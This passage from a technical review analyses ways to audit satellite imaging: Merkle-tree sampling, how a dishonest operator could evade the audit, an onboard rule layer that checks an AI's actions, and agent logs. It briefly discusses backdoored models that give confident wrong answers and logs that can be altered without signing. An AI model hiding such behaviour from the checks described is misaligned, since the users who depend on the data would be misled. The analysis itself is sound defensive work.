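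The satellite also has to store every frame until the user's requests arrive, which takes 47 GB for 10,000 frames of this size. It can then delete the frames that weren't requested. A satellite that contacts the ground every orbit therefore needs room for about one orbit's frames, plus a reserve for missed contacts. Delgado-Rosa and colleagues' design overwrites empty frames immediately, so it would need more storage to support such an audit.

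The user has to contribute a random number to the choice of sample after receiving the root. Letting the satellite calculate the sample from the root alone would avoid the wait, but a dishonest operator could then make a trivial change to one frame, which changes the root and the sample, and repeat this until the sample missed all the false results. With 1% of the results false, this would take about 20 attempts on average.

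### How an operator could get around it

An operator asked for a frame it doesn't want to hand over could say that radiation destroyed it. The user should agree in advance on a small allowance for missing frames and treat any beyond it as failures. If the satellite normally loses 1 frame in 1,000, an audit of 300 frames would find three or more missing only about 0.4% of the time.

A more serious weakness is that an intruder could alter data before it is hashed. A frame replaced before hashing would pass the audit, so hashing has to happen in a protected device beside the sensor, as signing at capture does.

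The tree also contains only frames that the camera took. An operator who wants to avoid photographing a harbour can switch the camera off or point it elsewhere. Comparing the number of frames and their times with the imaging plan can reveal the gap, but cannot show what the camera would have recorded.

Onboard software that decides where to point the camera can leave a similar gap. CogniSAT-6 cancels the main image when it looks ahead and finds cloud. But Chien and colleagues explain that it looks ahead with the same camera, so the satellite could include those earlier pictures in the tree, and a user could then check whether there was cloud.

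### Requests aimed at important places

Users rarely care equally about every frame. If 200 of the 10,000 frames show harbours and the user uses 100 of the 300 requests on them, the chance of finding a single false result at a harbour rises from 3% to 50%, while the chance for a single false result elsewhere falls only from 3% to 2%. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking the computations of language models, similarly allows a rule to divide its random sample among groups.

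The user should work out which frames show harbours by using the satellite's published orbit and the frame times. If the user relied on the place names in the satellite's records, an operator could hide a harbour by labelling it open sea.

Requests aimed at particular places reveal which places interest the user. An operator who learns that only harbours are checked can also safely falsify data from everywhere else. Keeping some requests random reduces both problems.

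### Glass Box at Orbit

Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, propose that a small satellite check and record its own AI's decisions, using a layer of software between the AI and the rest of the satellite. Before the AI can act, the software applies six rules, which cover spare power, temperature, collision risk, battery charge, radiation and the AI's confidence. It then approves the action, blocks it, or flags it and substitutes a safer one. The software logs each decision, and the satellite must report any flagged problem to the ground within two orbits.

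In the paper's worked example, the AI requests a search of an image for wildfires three minutes before the satellite enters the Earth's shadow. The solar panels supply 4.20 watts, other equipment uses 3.70 and the search would use 0.52, leaving a shortage of 0.02 watts. The rules require 0.5 watts to spare, so the software flags the request and delays the search by six minutes, when the satellite is supposed to be back in sunlight. This timing is wrong, because a satellite at 550 km typically spends about 35 minutes of each orbit in shadow and would still be in the dark.

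The confidence rule is the most relevant to data integrity. The software runs the model 20 times with different parts randomly switched off and measures how uncertain the combined answer is. For a yes-or-no question, the paper's limit would reject answers less than about 76% certain. This could catch some radiation damage, but a model with a hidden trigger may give wrong answers with high confidence. The 20 runs also weaken the paper's claim that checking time does not depend on model size, because the proof covers only the time for the comparison with the limit, not the runs needed to measure the uncertainty.

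Barma and colleagues say their paper contains only architecture and analysis. They used standard software to check that the rules were logically consistent, but they report no measurements on real hardware and no flights.

As designed, Glass Box protects the satellite more than the user. None of its rules prevents the AI from deleting a clear image. The paper also does not describe signing or hashing the log, so someone who controls the software could remove an entry without the user knowing it had existed. Numbering the entries and including them in the audit's Merkle tree would make later changes detectable.

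### SAT-Edge-Agent

He and Xu (2026), in *SAT-Edge-Agent*, built a system that combines an object detector with a language model and shows each step of its work. They ran it on the ground, on a low-power computer board with eight processor cores and 31 GB of memory.

A user asks a question about an image in ordinary language. The system reports that it has started, calls the detector, sends the detector's list, writes a summary and reports that it has finished. Sending the list separately helps because a summary can leave things out. In one test image, the detector listed seven aircraft, two of them Airbus A220s. If the summary had mentioned only the two A220s, a user with the list would have noticed that the other five were missing.

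The system also reports some of its own failures. When a request named two images and one was unavailable, the record showed two images requested, one processed and one failed, so the user knew the answer was incomplete.

He and Xu timed two fixed tasks 20 times each, and all 40 runs finished. A question about one image took 29 seconds on average, and a question about two took 61. The detector accounted for about 3% of that time. The tests did not measure whether the detections were correct, and the coordinates came from the image collection's labels, not from the system.

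The records do not yet protect against a dishonest operator, because the software that does the work also writes them, and nothing in the paper suggests that it signs them. The hash list that He and Xu published covers the files they released, not the original runs. They withheld the raw logs, the detector's weights and the exact model of the board. Outsiders can recalculate the averages but cannot confirm that the board produced the records.

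To make the records suitable for an audit, the system could add hashes of the image, the detector and the list to each one, and a protected chip could sign them. Answering a question about one frame takes 29 seconds, so doing this for 10,000 frames would take more than three days, while the detector alone would need about two and a half hours. A satellite could therefore keep a detector record for every frame and use the language model only for the few that someone asks about.
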